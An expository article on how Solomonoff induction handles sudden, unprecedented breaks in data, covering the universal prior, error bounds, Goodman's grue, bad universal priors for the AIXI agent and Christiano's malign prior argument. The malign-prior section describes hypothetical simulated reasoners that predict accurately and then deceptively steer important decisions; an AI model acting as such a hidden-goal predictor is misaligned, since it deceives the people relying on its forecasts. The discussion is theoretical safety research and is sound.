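# How Solomonoff Induction Treats Sudden, Unprecedented Changes in Its Data

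## How Solomonoff induction predicts a stream of data

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given the symbols of a sequence so far, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It bases these probabilities on all the computer programs that could have produced those symbols, giving shorter programs more weight. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas in a report in November 1960. He published the fuller theory in a two-part paper in 1964. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970.

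No computer can calculate the theory's probabilities exactly, but Solomonoff still thought it useful as a "Gold Standard" for judging practical methods. Hutter (2007) takes this remark as his motto in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. The theory is appealing partly because it assumes so little about where the data come from, which also makes it useful for studying sudden change. For example, a thermometer may report plausible temperatures every minute for ten years and then get stuck on a single number forever. The ten years of readings contain no example of this, but a predictor that learns only from them must still give it some probability.

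### The machine and its programs

The theory starts from an idealised computer called a monotone Turing machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses what is now the standard description. The machine has a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape, and it moves along both in one direction. It also has a work tape for calculations, on which it can move back and forth. The one-way output tape matters for prediction because the machine cannot take back a symbol it has written, so its output grows as a record of observations does. The machine need not halt. For simplicity, all symbols here are 0s and 1s.

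A machine is universal if it can imitate every other machine of this kind, provided that its input begins with a code for the machine in question. Now let fair coin flips fill the input tape of a universal machine. Most random inputs lead to nothing of interest, but some make the machine print a particular string x, perhaps with more symbols after it. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

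M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program here is any finite string of input bits, and it is minimal for x if the machine has to read all of its bits before it finishes printing x. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) warns against confusing "minimal" with "shortest". Many different minimal programs print the same x, and all of them count towards M(x).

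A program's weight is the probability of producing it by coin flips. A particular string of 5 bits turns up with probability 1/32 and a particular string of 12 bits with probability 1/4096, so each extra bit halves the weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) get the same weights by counting. They treat all inputs of some large length L as equally likely. A 5-bit program that prints x still prints x whatever bits follow it, so 2^(L−5) of the 2^L inputs begin with that program and run it, which again gives it a weight of 1/32. The preference for short programs therefore follows from treating all long inputs as equally likely.

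### Prediction as elimination

After the data x, Solomonoff induction gives a next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x). This is the total weight of the programs that print x and then a, divided by the total weight of all the programs that print x. For example, suppose that a toy machine has only three programs and that the data so far are six 1s.

| Length of program | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
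| 5 bits | 1s for ever | 128/4096 |
| 8 bits | six 1s, then 0s for ever | 16/4096 |
| 12 bits | six 1s, a single 0, then 1s for ever | 1/4096 |

All three programs fit the data, and their weights add up to 145/4096. The 5-bit program continues with a 1 and the other two continue with a 0, so the probability of a 1 is 128/145, or 88.3%, and the probability of a 0 is 17/145, or 11.7%.

Suppose the next symbol is a 0. The 5-bit program's output now disagrees with the data, so it drops out of the sum for good, and the total weight falls to 17/4096. The 8-bit program then predicts a 0 and the 12-bit program a 1, so the symbol after that is a 0 with probability 16/17 (94.1%) and a 1 with probability 1/17 (5.9%). The odds between these two programs are still 16 to 1, as they were before the surprise. Their shares grew only because the total shrank. Both programs were in the sum from the start and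 had fitted the six 1s exactly as well as the program that failed.

The lengths in this example are made up, and for a real universal machine the sum has infinitely many terms. The procedure is still to discard every program that contradicts the data and use the weights of the rest to make the prediction.

Hypotheses that involve chance lose weight gradually. If one hypothesis is that the data are all 1s and another is that they come from a fair coin, ten 1s in a row leave the weight of the first hypothesis unchanged and divide the weight of the second by 1,024. A 0 would then eliminate the first hypothesis but only halve the weight of the second.

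### Missing probability

If the toy machine's 12-bit program instead prints six 1s and then nothing more, the total weight after six 1s is still 145/4096. A next symbol of 1 has weight 128/4096, and a next symbol of 0 has weight 16/4096. The remaining 1/4096 is the weight of the 12-bit program, which goes to neither symbol because the program prints no seventh symbol.

A function that allows such gaps is a semimeasure. It gives the empty string a probability of at most one, and it gives any string x at least as much probability as x0 and x1 together. If equality holds in every case, it is an ordinary probability measure. The deficit at a given step is M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1), divided by M(x). In the example it is 1/145, about 0.7%. For M itself, the deficit comes from the weight of the programs that print exactly x and then nothing more, because they either halt or run forever without printing.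 Wood and colleagues prove that such programs exist for every x, so the deficit is never zero. Writers disagree about whether it represents a real chance that the data will end, which some interpret as an agent's chance of death.

Normalisation removes the deficit by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, the predictor divides by 144 instead of 145, which gives probabilities of 88.9% for a 1 and 11.1% for a 0. The odds of a 1 against a 0 stay at 8 to 1. Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that normalisation never lowers the probability of any string, so the normalised version predicts at least as well as M.

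The silent programs can't be left out from the beginning because of the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A program that has printed x and then calculated for a million steps may print its next symbol one step later, or never. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can determine which programs compute proper probability measures, so nobody can filter out the rest.

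Solomonoff considered a mixture over computable measures only. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why this cannot give a computable predictor, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a stream by calculating its probabilities at each step and choosing a symbol to which it gives at most one half. This procedure makes the stream computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, however long it runs, so no computable predictor can learn every computable stream.

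Levin widened the class of hypotheses to include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a rising series of estimates that converges to each of its values. A program can list this wider class because it no longer has to check that each member always delivers a next symbol. As a result, the probabilities a member assigns to the possible next symbols can sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the deficit.

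M also belongs to the wider class. The calculation Leike and Hutter describe runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) to a running total each time a program finishes printing x. The total approaches M(x) and never exceeds it, but there is no way to tell how much weight remains to be added. Predictions are harder to compute because they are ratios of two such totals, so an estimate can rise or fall. It converges to the right value in the limit, but nothing indicates when it has reached that value. Leike and Hutter also consider removing every program with a finite output. For some universal machines, the resulting probabilities cannot be computed even in the limit.

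### Complexity, and M as a mixture

The theory often uses two measures of complexity. The prefix complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell from the program alone where it ends. The monotone complexity Km(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

The two complexities differ for a string of a million 1s. A program that prints the string and halts has to encode the number one million. Hutter's upper bound on the complexity of a number n is about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n bits plus a constant, which for a million is fewer than 30 bits plus the constant. A program that prints 1s forever doesn't need to encode a number, so Km stays below the same small constant however many 1s there are. For a million coin flips, both complexities are around a million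 bits, because a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

K also applies to hypotheses. If ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes it in Levin's sense. This leads to a second way of defining the universal predictor, as a weighted average over all such hypotheses:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

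M adds up the weights of deterministic programs, while ξ averages over hypotheses that may involve chance, but the two are connected because random bits on the universal machine's input tape can supply the chance. For example, suppose a machine copies its input to its output, and its code on the universal machine is c bits long. To print a particular string of n symbols, the universal machine needs this code followed by the string, c + n bits in all. The weight is 2^(−c) · 2^(−n), which is the fair coin's probability for the string multiplied by a fixed weight of 2^(−c).

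The same goes for every other machine. Wood and colleagues group the programs in M by the machine code they begin with, which turns the sum into a weighted average over semimeasures. They then prove the converse, that every universal mixture with suitable weights equals M for some universal machine, so the two constructions define the same set of priors. For a fixed machine and the weights 2^(−K(ν)), M and ξ agree to within a constant factor.

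### Dominance and the limit on total error

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Applied to the mixture, this gives the property called dominance: for every lower semicomputable ν and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), up to a constant factor that does not depend on x.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives a version of the bound with no loose constant, in which the length of a machine's code replaces K(ν). Any computable predictor is among the hypotheses, so M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that predictor gives it. Sterkenburg expresses this as a limit on regret. A predictor's score at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came. On any sequence, a mixture's total score exceeds that of a component by at most the negative logarithm of the component's initial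 weight.

The main result about prediction errors applies to any infinite stream α₁, α₂, α₃, … that a program of k bits prints. The error at each step is the probability that M did not assign to the correct symbol, 1 − M(αₜ | the symbols before it).

1. The program of k bits is one of the terms in M, so M(α₁…αₙ) ≥ 2^(−k) for every n.
2. M(α₁…αₙ) is also the product of the probabilities that M gave to the correct symbol at each of the n steps. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities therefore add up to at most k ln 2.
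3. For any probability p, 1 − p is no larger than −ln p. So the errors add up to at most k ln 2 as well.

Hutter states the result with Km(α₁…αₙ) instead of k; the two are equal when the program is the shortest one available. For a stream that a 100-bit program can print, the errors over all time total at most 69.3. M can give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less no more than 138 times, since each time adds at least 0.5 to the total. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so M's probability for the correct symbol tends to one.

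Many streams are partly random, and no predictor can bring its errors on them to zero, so M's predictions are compared with the true probabilities instead. Let μ be a computable source, meaning a probability distribution over streams that a program can calculate. Hutter measures the gap between M's probabilities for the next symbol and μ's by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over the possible symbols of (√M − √μ)². The expected total of these gaps over all time is at most K(μ) ln 2, plus a constant for the difference between M and ξ. The proof again uses dominance. The expected total is no larger than the expected logarithm of the ratio between μ's probability for the data and the mixture's, and by dominance this ratio is at most 2^K(μ). *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) lists other distances for which the same bound holds, including the squared Euclidean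 distance.

If the source is a fair coin and M gives one side a 60% probability, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.01. If K(μ) were 100 bits, the allowance of 69.3 would cover some 6,800 errors of that size. For a fair coin, K(μ) is far lower, and M gets close to 50% much sooner.

### What the bounds assume, and what they leave out

Both bounds hold even when the symbols depend on one another and the source is non-stationary, meaning that its statistics change over time. Many older methods assume independence or stationarity. Laplace, for example, calculated the chance that the sun would fail to rise by treating each day as another draw from the same urn, a model that Hutter considers more than questionable for sunrises. M requires only a program behind the data, and what the program does can depend on everything that has happened so far or on the step number. A source that behaves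 like a fair coin for a thousand steps and then produces only 1s is a single computable source, and its K(μ) includes the bits needed to specify the changeover.

Both bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. The 69.3 units of error allowed for a 100-bit stream may all fall within the first few hundred steps, or most of them may come after a billion steps of nearly perfect prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, but this result does not identify the exceptions. Hutter says that the total bounds give no guarantee about the next symbol after a given number of observations, and his bounds for a single step are much weaker. This limitation matters for sudden changes because the errors they cause come late in the stream.

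All of these quantities depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff proved and a 1961 report by Marvin Minsky mentioned, limits this dependence. If U and V are both universal, then U can run any program written for V once it has a translator, a fixed piece of code that makes it imitate V. The shortest program for a string on U is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest one on V, where c is the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, so changing the machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. M changes by at most a constant factor, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes. With a translator of 200 bits, the factor could be as large as 2^200. Hutter accepts that predictions from data shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary, which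 critics of the theory consider a serious objection.

After one simple rule has fitted a long stream perfectly, the rule may change, as it did when the 1s in the toy example gave way to a 0. The readings may instead go blank, so that symbols keep arriving but all have the same empty value whatever happens outside. Or the stream may stop. The first two cases still produce strings of symbols, and M assigns them probabilities as it does to any other string. When a stream stops, there is no next symbol to assign a probability to, and the only part of M that could correspond to the event is the deficit.

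## What a hypothesis of a sudden break costs

Solomonoff induction has no special penalty for unprecedented events, because the length of a hypothesis does not depend on how often an event has occurred before. Suppose a stream has alternated between 0 and 1 for a million steps. One hypothesis says that it now turns to 1s forever, and another says that it now shows a particular irregular sequence of a thousand 0s and 1s before going back to alternating. Neither change has a precedent in the data. The irregular sequence arguably looks more like the past, because it keeps mixing the two symbols, but a program for it has to contain the sequence nearly in full, which takes about 1,000 bits. Turning to 1s takes a few bits, plus the bits needed to specify when the change happens.

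### Breaks at a stated step

A timed break is one that a hypothesis places at a stated step number, so that an old rule holds until step n and a new rule holds afterwards. One way to write a program for this is to join three pieces: a program for the old rule, a program for the number n, and a program that turns the old rule into the new one. Their lengths add up, which gives

K(old rule until step n, then new rule) ≤ K(old rule) + K(n) + K(new rule | old rule) + a constant.

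K(new rule | old rule) is the length of the shortest program that produces the new rule given the old rule as input. The hypothesis that nothing changes takes only K(old rule) bits to describe, so the break adds at most K(n) + K(new rule | old rule) bits, apart from the constant.

A thermometer that reports every minute produces about 5.3 million readings in ten years. Hutter's bound on K(n) is about 31 bits for a typical number of that size, leaving out the constant. If the thermometer then sticks, the new rule is an instruction to repeat the last reading. If that instruction takes 9 bits, the break adds 40 bits in total, and the hypothesis that the thermometer sticks starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the hypothesis that it keeps working. A switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit would add more bits, since the program would also have to contain the conversion formula. A switch to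 printing a stranger's diary would add roughly as many bits as it takes to encode the diary.

K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n, so it does not rise steadily with n. Step 4,194,304 is 2^22, and the exponent 22 takes only about 9 bits to describe, whereas a typical step nearby takes 31 bits. M therefore gives a break at step 4,194,304 far more weight than a break at most of the steps around it, although thermometers are no more likely to fail at powers of two than at other steps.

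### Breaks without a date

A triggered break depends on an event instead of a step number. Suppose the stream also carries the voltage of the thermometer's battery. A hypothesis can then predict that the readings will stick as soon as the voltage falls below 2 volts. Its program contains the threshold and the instruction to repeat the last reading, but no date, because the voltage data determine when the break happens. The program is therefore the same length whether the battery lasts five years or fifty.

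The event may also occur in the process that a hypothesis models but never appear in the data. For example, a program might simulate a battery that nobody measures. To predict the failure to the minute, the program must specify the starting charge and rate of drain so precisely that their digits take about as many bits as the date would have. A hypothesis can omit those digits by treating the charge as random, but it then spreads its probability over many possible dates.

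Some breaks already follow from a simple law. Suppose a stream of whole numbers, whose format allows numbers well above 255, has counted from 0 to 255 once. If the numbers come from an unlimited counter, the next one is 256. If they come from an eight-bit counter, the next one is 0, because the counter stores only eight binary digits and adding one to 11111111 carries into a ninth. The drop from 255 to 0 looks as sudden as any other break, but the counter produces it by the same rule as every other step, adding one and keeping the last eight digits.

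To turn the unlimited counter into the eight-bit one, a program needs only the width, 8. By the same bound as before, this takes about 6 bits, while a typical number in the region of 256 takes about 14. A counter that drops back at 256 is therefore about 8 bits cheaper than one that drops back at an arbitrary count such as 217. The gap widens quickly with the width of the counter (the figures leave out the constants):

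| Width of counter | Count at which it returns to 0 | Bits for the width | Bits for a typical number as large as the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 6 | 14 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8 | 24 |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 10 | 42 |

If specifying the width adds 6 bits to the eight-bit counter's program, the unlimited counter has 64 times the weight. If these are the only two hypotheses, the next number is 256 with probability 98.5% and 0 with probability 1.5%. But on a machine whose built-in addition works on eight binary digits, the eight-bit counter needs no extra instruction, while the unlimited counter needs code for carrying into a second block of digits. If that code makes the unlimited counter's program 6 bits longer than the eight-bit counter's, the next number is 0 with probability 98.5% and 256 with probability 1.5%.

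Physical laws can have the same effect. A theory in which stars burn a limited supply of fuel implies that sunrises will end, and its program doesn't have to specify when. To predict sunrises forever, the program would have to include an exception for the sun.

### Why good predictions do not count against a later break

The theory keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, including those that predict a break still to come. Rathmanner and Hutter trace this policy back to Epicurus. Suppose two hypotheses have prior weights w₁ and w₂ and assign the data x probabilities ν₁(x) and ν₂(x). After x, the odds between them are w₁ν₁(x) to w₂ν₂(x). As long as the two hypotheses have made the same predictions, ν₁(x) equals ν₂(x), and the odds are still w₁ to w₂.

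With 40 extra bits for the break, the odds against the hypothesis that a thermometer sticks at the end of year ten are about a trillion to one on the first day. They are still about a trillion to one on the last day of year ten, after five million accurate readings. Those readings have eliminated the hypotheses that put the break earlier, along with many others that predicted badly, but they are not evidence against the hypotheses that put it later.

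The odds can shift before the break only if the two hypotheses assign different probabilities to the earlier data. A hypothesis that only adds a date for the break predicts the same earlier data as its rival, but one that includes a mechanism for the break may not. Suppose a hypothesis that includes a dying battery gives each new voltage reading a probability of 1/2, and one without it gives 1/8. Each reading then shifts the odds toward the dying battery by a factor of four, or two bits. Twenty readings make up for a handicap of 40 bits, so the break can become likely before it happens.

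### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in 1955 as the "new riddle of induction". He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. In the usual simplified version, grue things are green until a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined before the date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald examined afterwards.

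Solomonoff induction seems to offer an answer, because specifying when a break happens takes extra bits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates this with two short Python programs. One prints 0s forever, and the other prints ten 0s and then 1s. Not counting indentation, they are 19 and 54 characters long. The second is longer because it needs a counter, a limit for the counter and a second print instruction. Moving the break from the eleventh symbol to about the millionth adds only five digits to the limit.

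Goodman had anticipated this kind of answer. If "bleen" means blue until the date and green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as grue until the date and bleen after it, so "green" would be the word that needs a date. Programming languages raise the same difficulty, because the length of a program depends on which operations are built into the language. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, 0s followed by 1s have a shorter program than 0s forever. Describing the gruesome machine in the ordinary machine's language requires the date, but so does describing the ordinary machine in the gruesome machine's language, where the built-in date has to be cancelled. Program length alone therefore cannot settle which machine is the odd one.

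### Universal priors that favour a break

The invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice of machine to a constant number of bits, but the constant can be large enough to reverse any particular comparison. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a simple recipe for such a reversal. If ξ is any universal mixture and ρ is any lower semicomputable hypothesis, then a weighted average such as 0.99ρ + 0.01ξ is also a universal mixture, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps some positive weight. Suppose ρ is the hypothesis that the stream shows 0s for 999,999 steps and 1s from step one million onwards. After 999,999 zeros, ρ has fitted perfectly and still holds at least 99% of the weight, so the predictor gives a 1 at the next step a probability of at least 99%.

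The damage is limited for a predictor that only observes. If the next symbol is another 0, ρ is ruled out and the predictor continues with ξ alone. Its total score over all time is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, worse than ξ's, by the bound on a mixture's regret. But someone could still design a bad prior that concentrates this loss on a step they choose.

Leike and Hutter focus mainly on agents, for which the consequences can be permanent. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows some fixed policy. The first time the agent deviates from that policy, all rewards drop to zero and stay there. This is a triggered break, with the agent's own action as the trigger.

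The prior has a parameter ε, which can be as small as we like. While the agent follows the policy, every observation fits the threatening environment and ξ equally well, so the threatening environment's share stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% for ε = 0.01. The agent sticks to the policy whenever the policy's expected reward under ξ is above ε, so it never tests the threat. In Leike and Hutter's example, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, and an agent stuck with it earns less than one that guesses at random. By contrast, a hypothesis that predicts a break on a set date is tested when the date arrives, whatever the predictor does.

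A rule meant to exclude unnatural machines by requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine can still admit a dogmatic one. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. The rule also requires a reference machine for measuring the translators, so the problem of choosing a machine remains. Leike and Hutter describe an earlier attempt by Markus Müller to avoid that choice. He gave each universal machine a probability that depended on how easily other machines could imitate it, and looked for a set of probabilities that this procedure would leave unchanged, but no such set exists. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes the question of whether the free choice of machine makes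 complexity subjective, and these results give little reason to doubt that it does.

### The convergence reply and Neth's dilemma

The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Neth derives this from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem. The theorem applies to any two priors that give probability zero to the same events. Normalised universal priors meet this condition, since each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The largest difference between the probabilities that two such priors give to any future event therefore tends to zero as the data grow. This holds "almost surely", meaning that any exceptional data streams together have probability zero.

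The predictor can converge even though the odds between a break on any given future date and no break stay at their prior value until that date. The weights of all the timed breaks have a finite sum, so the total weight of the breaks still ahead shrinks towards zero as the dates pass. In the long run, even a predictor with a gruesome machine therefore assigns almost no probability to the 0s turning into 1s.

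The theorem does not specify how long this takes. For any date, however distant, there is a universal machine whose prior assigns 99% probability to a break on that date, and data from before the date cannot correct it. Neth, citing the philosopher Adam Elga, accepts that convergence does not answer worries about the short run. After any finite number of green emeralds, convergence still gives no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than grue. For a break that has not happened yet, the short run lasts until the date of the break.

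No computer can calculate a universal prior, but supporters reply that computable approximations are good enough. Neth argues that this second defence undermines the appeal to convergence. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable stream. Two approximations may give zero to different streams, in which case they do not meet the theorem's condition. According to a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, at least one of them must then give positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. The difference between a natural and a gruesome machine might therefore last forever. We could use only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but that would rule out some computable streams in advance, which the theory was meant to avoid.

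The dilemma is that the universal prior converges but is uncomputable, while its computable approximations may not converge. One could reply that the universal prior represents our real beliefs and the approximations only help us report them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior at all. For sudden breaks, Elga's point seems more serious than this dilemma, because it applies even to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power.

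### Simulated reasoners as cheap hypotheses

The researcher Paul Christiano has argued that certain breaks take far fewer bits to specify than one would think, because intelligent beings inside a hypothesis could bring them about. Xu (2020), *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out this informal argument step by step. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists it among ten posts from 2018 to 2025 about the argument and related ideas.

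Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The prior does not penalize long calculations, and the early universe may have a shorter description than the present Earth, so simulating the whole universe may well take the shortest program. That program still needs a read-out rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies which feature of the modelled world appears as the data. Picking out one person's typing from an entire universe may take a great many bits.

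Another program simulates a different, simpler universe in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants realize that some short read-out rules would turn their universe into a hypothesis in other people's universal priors. They take control of a place that such a rule would read, simulate worlds like ours, and copy to that place what the person in our world types. The output matches our data, so the hypothesis survives. When a prediction is about to influence an important decision, they instead write whatever would steer the decision their way.

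Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The shortest program Xu cites for it is 6 bytes long. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a read-out rule that samples one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. By comparison, the observations that lead up to an important decision based on the universal prior might contain a million bytes of information. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern is the least certain of these figures. It is Xu's guess as a non-expert, and nobody has shown that a pattern of that size can produce life.

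The inhabitants could also limit their accurate predictions to the cases that benefit them. They gain nothing by predicting well in worlds where nobody uses a universal prior that favours them, or in decisions that don't matter to them. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, they could gain a factor equivalent to 30 to 40 bits.

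An obvious objection is that a program that predicts correctly for N steps and then deviates must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that nobody has to write the deviation into the program, because it follows from what the inhabitants want, just as the drop to 0 follows from the width of the eight-bit counter. This counters the claim that the deviation must add length, but it does not show that the whole program is short, since the program still has to specify a universe that produces such beings and a read-out rule that they can control.

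*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes Wei Dai's breakdown of this total. The shortest program for our observations contains the laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer to our planet. The shortest program for a simulation of them contains its own universe's laws and starting conditions, and a pointer to the simulation. If both universes have the same laws and equally simple starting conditions, the programs can differ in length only because of their pointers, and a pointer to one simulation may be no longer than a pointer to one planet. A trillion simulations would then together outweigh the real planet.

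Wyeth once rejected the argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. A sensor could in principle sit inside a star or a dust cloud, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that it is on a robot or attached to a brain. The simulators are only interested in decision-makers, so their hypothesis provides much of this information without extra bits. A critical review of Xu's post makes a similar point, concluding that the problem would affect any powerful reasoner that favours simple hypotheses and needs a read-out rule to connect them to its own observations.

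One of Wyeth's remaining reservations is that a complete hypothesis has to specify when the simulators intervene. If they choose moments with short descriptions, those moments become rarer with time, because fewer than 2^20 step numbers (about a million) have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, however long the stream runs. As these moments pass without incident, a predictor should eventually predict that nobody is going to intervene. Wyeth concedes that complexity grows so slowly that the fear of an intervention could last for many years. Dai adds that the simulators could keep intervening by stopping each simulation soon after an intervention and starting a new one from the undisturbed history.

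Other objections concern the simulators. Simulators in different universes may want opposite things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu answers that a single simple universe may dominate for any one decision. The simulators may also appear too late in their universe's history to control the simplest read-outs, many of which begin at the universe's first moment. The reply is that an honest simulation of our world would also have to specify a late starting point.

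The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that the simulators would also have to understand someone else's use of the prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of ordinary problems, but it doesn't show that there is a gap here. Wyeth adds that the simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and offer a great deal of computing power, and that its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

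In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one commenter appeals to the bounds on total prediction error. Another answers that a hypothesis containing goals could predict correctly for an arbitrarily long time before making a false prediction. The bounds limit how often this can happen but not when, so they don't rule it out.

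## How probable a break is at the next step, and ever

The bounds on total error do not limit the probability of a break at any particular step, but for a very simple stream there is a formula that does. Suppose that the data so far are n ones. Hutter proves that the universal prior gives a 0 as the next symbol a probability of

M(0 | 1ⁿ) = 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor,

where 1ⁿ means a string of n ones. The number of steps matters only through K(n), so a long run of 1s makes a 0 improbable unless n happens to have a short description.

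### Deriving the formula

The probability of a 0 after n ones is the ratio M(1ⁿ0)/M(1ⁿ). A short program that prints 1s forever contributes the same weight to M(1ⁿ) for every n, so the denominator always lies between that weight and 1. The remaining step is to find M(1ⁿ0), the total weight of the programs that print n ones and then a 0.

One such program is enough for the lower bound. It consists of some fixed code and the shortest self-delimiting program for n. The code runs the program for n, then prints that many 1s and a 0. If the code is c bits long, the whole program has K(n) + c bits, so M(1ⁿ0) is at least 2^(−K(n)−c).

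For the upper bound, take any program whose output begins with n ones and then a 0. We can turn it into a program that prints n by adding instructions to count the 1s before the first 0, print the count and halt. These instructions take a fixed number of bits, so the original program can be at most that many bits shorter than K(n).

This limits the weight of each program, but M adds up the weights of the infinitely many programs that print the same string. Hutter therefore considers the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on together. No stream can begin with two of them, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. A program can also approximate each of these probabilities from below. By a standard theorem, any list of probabilities P(n) with these two properties yields a code that describes each n in about −log₂ P(n) bits. K(n), the length of the shortest description of n, is therefore at most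 −log₂ M(1ⁿ0) plus a constant, which means that M(1ⁿ0) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Dividing by M(1ⁿ) changes only the constant.

The formula describes how the probability of a break changes with n, but it doesn't give the probability itself, because its constants may be large. Hutter counts 100 as a reasonable size for an additive constant, which would allow a factor of 2^100 in the probability.

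### Laplace's sunrises

Laplace's answer to the same question had no unknown constants, but it needed a much stronger assumption. He treated each sunrise as the toss of a coin with a fixed but unknown chance θ of success, and took all values of θ between 0 and 1 to be equally likely beforehand. The probability of n successes in a row is the average of θⁿ over these values, which is 1/(n+1). The probability of n+1 successes in a row is likewise 1/(n+2). Dividing 1/(n+2) by 1/(n+1) gives the probability that another success follows the first n, which is (n+1)/(n+2). The probability of a failure is therefore 1/(n+2).

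Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so his rule gives a probability of 1/1,826,215 that it will not rise tomorrow. He added at once that this figure applied only to someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, many critics overlooked the remark. One critic objected that by the same rule a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance.

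For most n, the universal prior's 2^(−K(n)) lies between 1/(n (log₂ n)²) and 1/n, leaving out constants. The lower figure comes from Hutter's bound on the complexity of a number. The upper one follows from Kraft's inequality, under which the values of 2^(−K(n)) for all n add up to at most 1, so only a vanishing fraction of them can exceed 1/n. If Laplace's count of sunrises is a typical number, the range for it runs from one in 790 million to one in 1.8 million. Laplace's own figure is at the top of this range, but because the range leaves out constants, we can't say which predictor gives a sunrise tomorrow the higher probability.

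### Magic numbers

Laplace's probability of a failure falls a little with every sunrise, but the universal prior's probability jumps whenever n has a short description, as powers of two do. Hutter calls such values of n "magic numbers". In his example, day 2^20, describing the exponent takes about 9 bits, while describing a typical number of similar size takes about 29. The 20-bit difference makes a break on day 2^20 about a million times as probable as on an ordinary day nearby.

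That figure leaves out the instruction to raise 2 to a power. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the difference shrinks to 10 bits and the factor to about a thousand. The formula's constant is missing too, so the 9 bits don't mean that the sun has a 1 in 512 chance of failing on day 2^20. With larger powers, the gap eventually exceeds any fixed number of extra bits. The exponent of 2^64 takes about 11 bits, but a typical number of that size takes about 76. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a run of a million 1s with a run of 982,093, a number with no obvious pattern. They expect the probability of a 0 to be higher after the million but still almost negligible.

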